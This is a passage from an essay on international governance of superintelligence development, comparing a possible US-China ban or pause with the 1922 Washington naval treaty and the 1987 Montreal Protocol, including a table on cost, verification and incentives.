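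The argument works much better for pacing than for a ban. If all American companies stopped, these figures suggest that Chinese ones would reach today's frontier in 7 to 14 months and could then pass it. That is enough time for careful testing, but Scher and colleagues want a treaty that can last for decades. As an opening offer, the United States could instead announce a short pause, invite China to match it, and resume development if China refused, having lost only part of its lead.

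Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would extend the American lead first, to gain time and leverage for later talks. They also recommend investing in verification and diplomacy, so this isn't simply a plan to race. But Chinese officials can't tell from tighter chip controls whether Washington wants leverage for talks or plans to win outright, because it would adopt the same controls in either case.

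### Battleships and spray cans

Rivals and competitors have agreed to stop building or making things before. Two treaties are useful here because they succeeded for different reasons.

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. They would scrap many ships and start almost no new ones for ten years. American and British tonnage would be equal, and Japan would have 60% as much. Battleships were ruinously expensive, and governments paid for them out of taxes soon after a world war. They also took years to build, in shipyards that anyone could watch. Everyone knew that the United States could outbuild the others if the race continued, which is the kind of leverage Salib has in mind. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60%. In return for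 Japan accepting that figure, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

The treaty held for over a decade, but the navies put their money into cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists had warned about them in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other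 country did so. Restraint was therefore the better choice whatever other countries did, whereas in a race at low risk the better choice is to keep racing. Members stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, later, funding.

| | Naval treaty, 1922 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Superintelligence, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to stop | Cost, and fear of war | Strong evidence of harm | Disputed risk of catastrophe |
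| Cost of stopping | Governments saved money | Modest, with substitutes coming | Very large for companies and investors |
| Can others see cheating? | Yes, in shipyards | Yes, from factory records and the air | Partly, through chips and data centres |
| Offer to the weaker side | Limits on Pacific bases | More time, and money | None so far |

A ban on superintelligence is more like the naval treaty, since it would be a bargain between a few military rivals over hardware that inspectors can count. But two conditions that held in 1922 are missing. Private investors pay for most of the AI race, so governments would not save that money, and a fall in the stock market might hurt them. The gap between the rivals is also wider. By the Korea Times figures, freezing computing power at today's levels would leave China with a fifth of the American amount, and three fifths was not enough to keep Japan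 in the naval treaty. A lasting deal would probably have to let China catch up in some area, perhaps access to chips for hospitals and industry, while both countries stayed below the same cap on training.

The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can start an agreement before all the evidence is in. In 1985 they signed a convention that set no limits on CFCs and mainly committed them to doing research and sharing data. They adopted the protocol two years later and tightened it repeatedly as the science improved. Burnham's compact and the American-Chinese incident channel could serve the same purpose as the 1985 convention if governments used them to collect evidence that both sides accepted. Better evidence is also the most direct way to change a government's estimate of *p*.

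Governments had time to act on the ozone layer because it thinned over decades. When scientists found in 2018 that someone was secretly making a banned CFC again, they could use air samples to trace much of it to eastern China before it did lasting damage. But developers can improve an AI system in months, and air samples would not reveal a secret training run.
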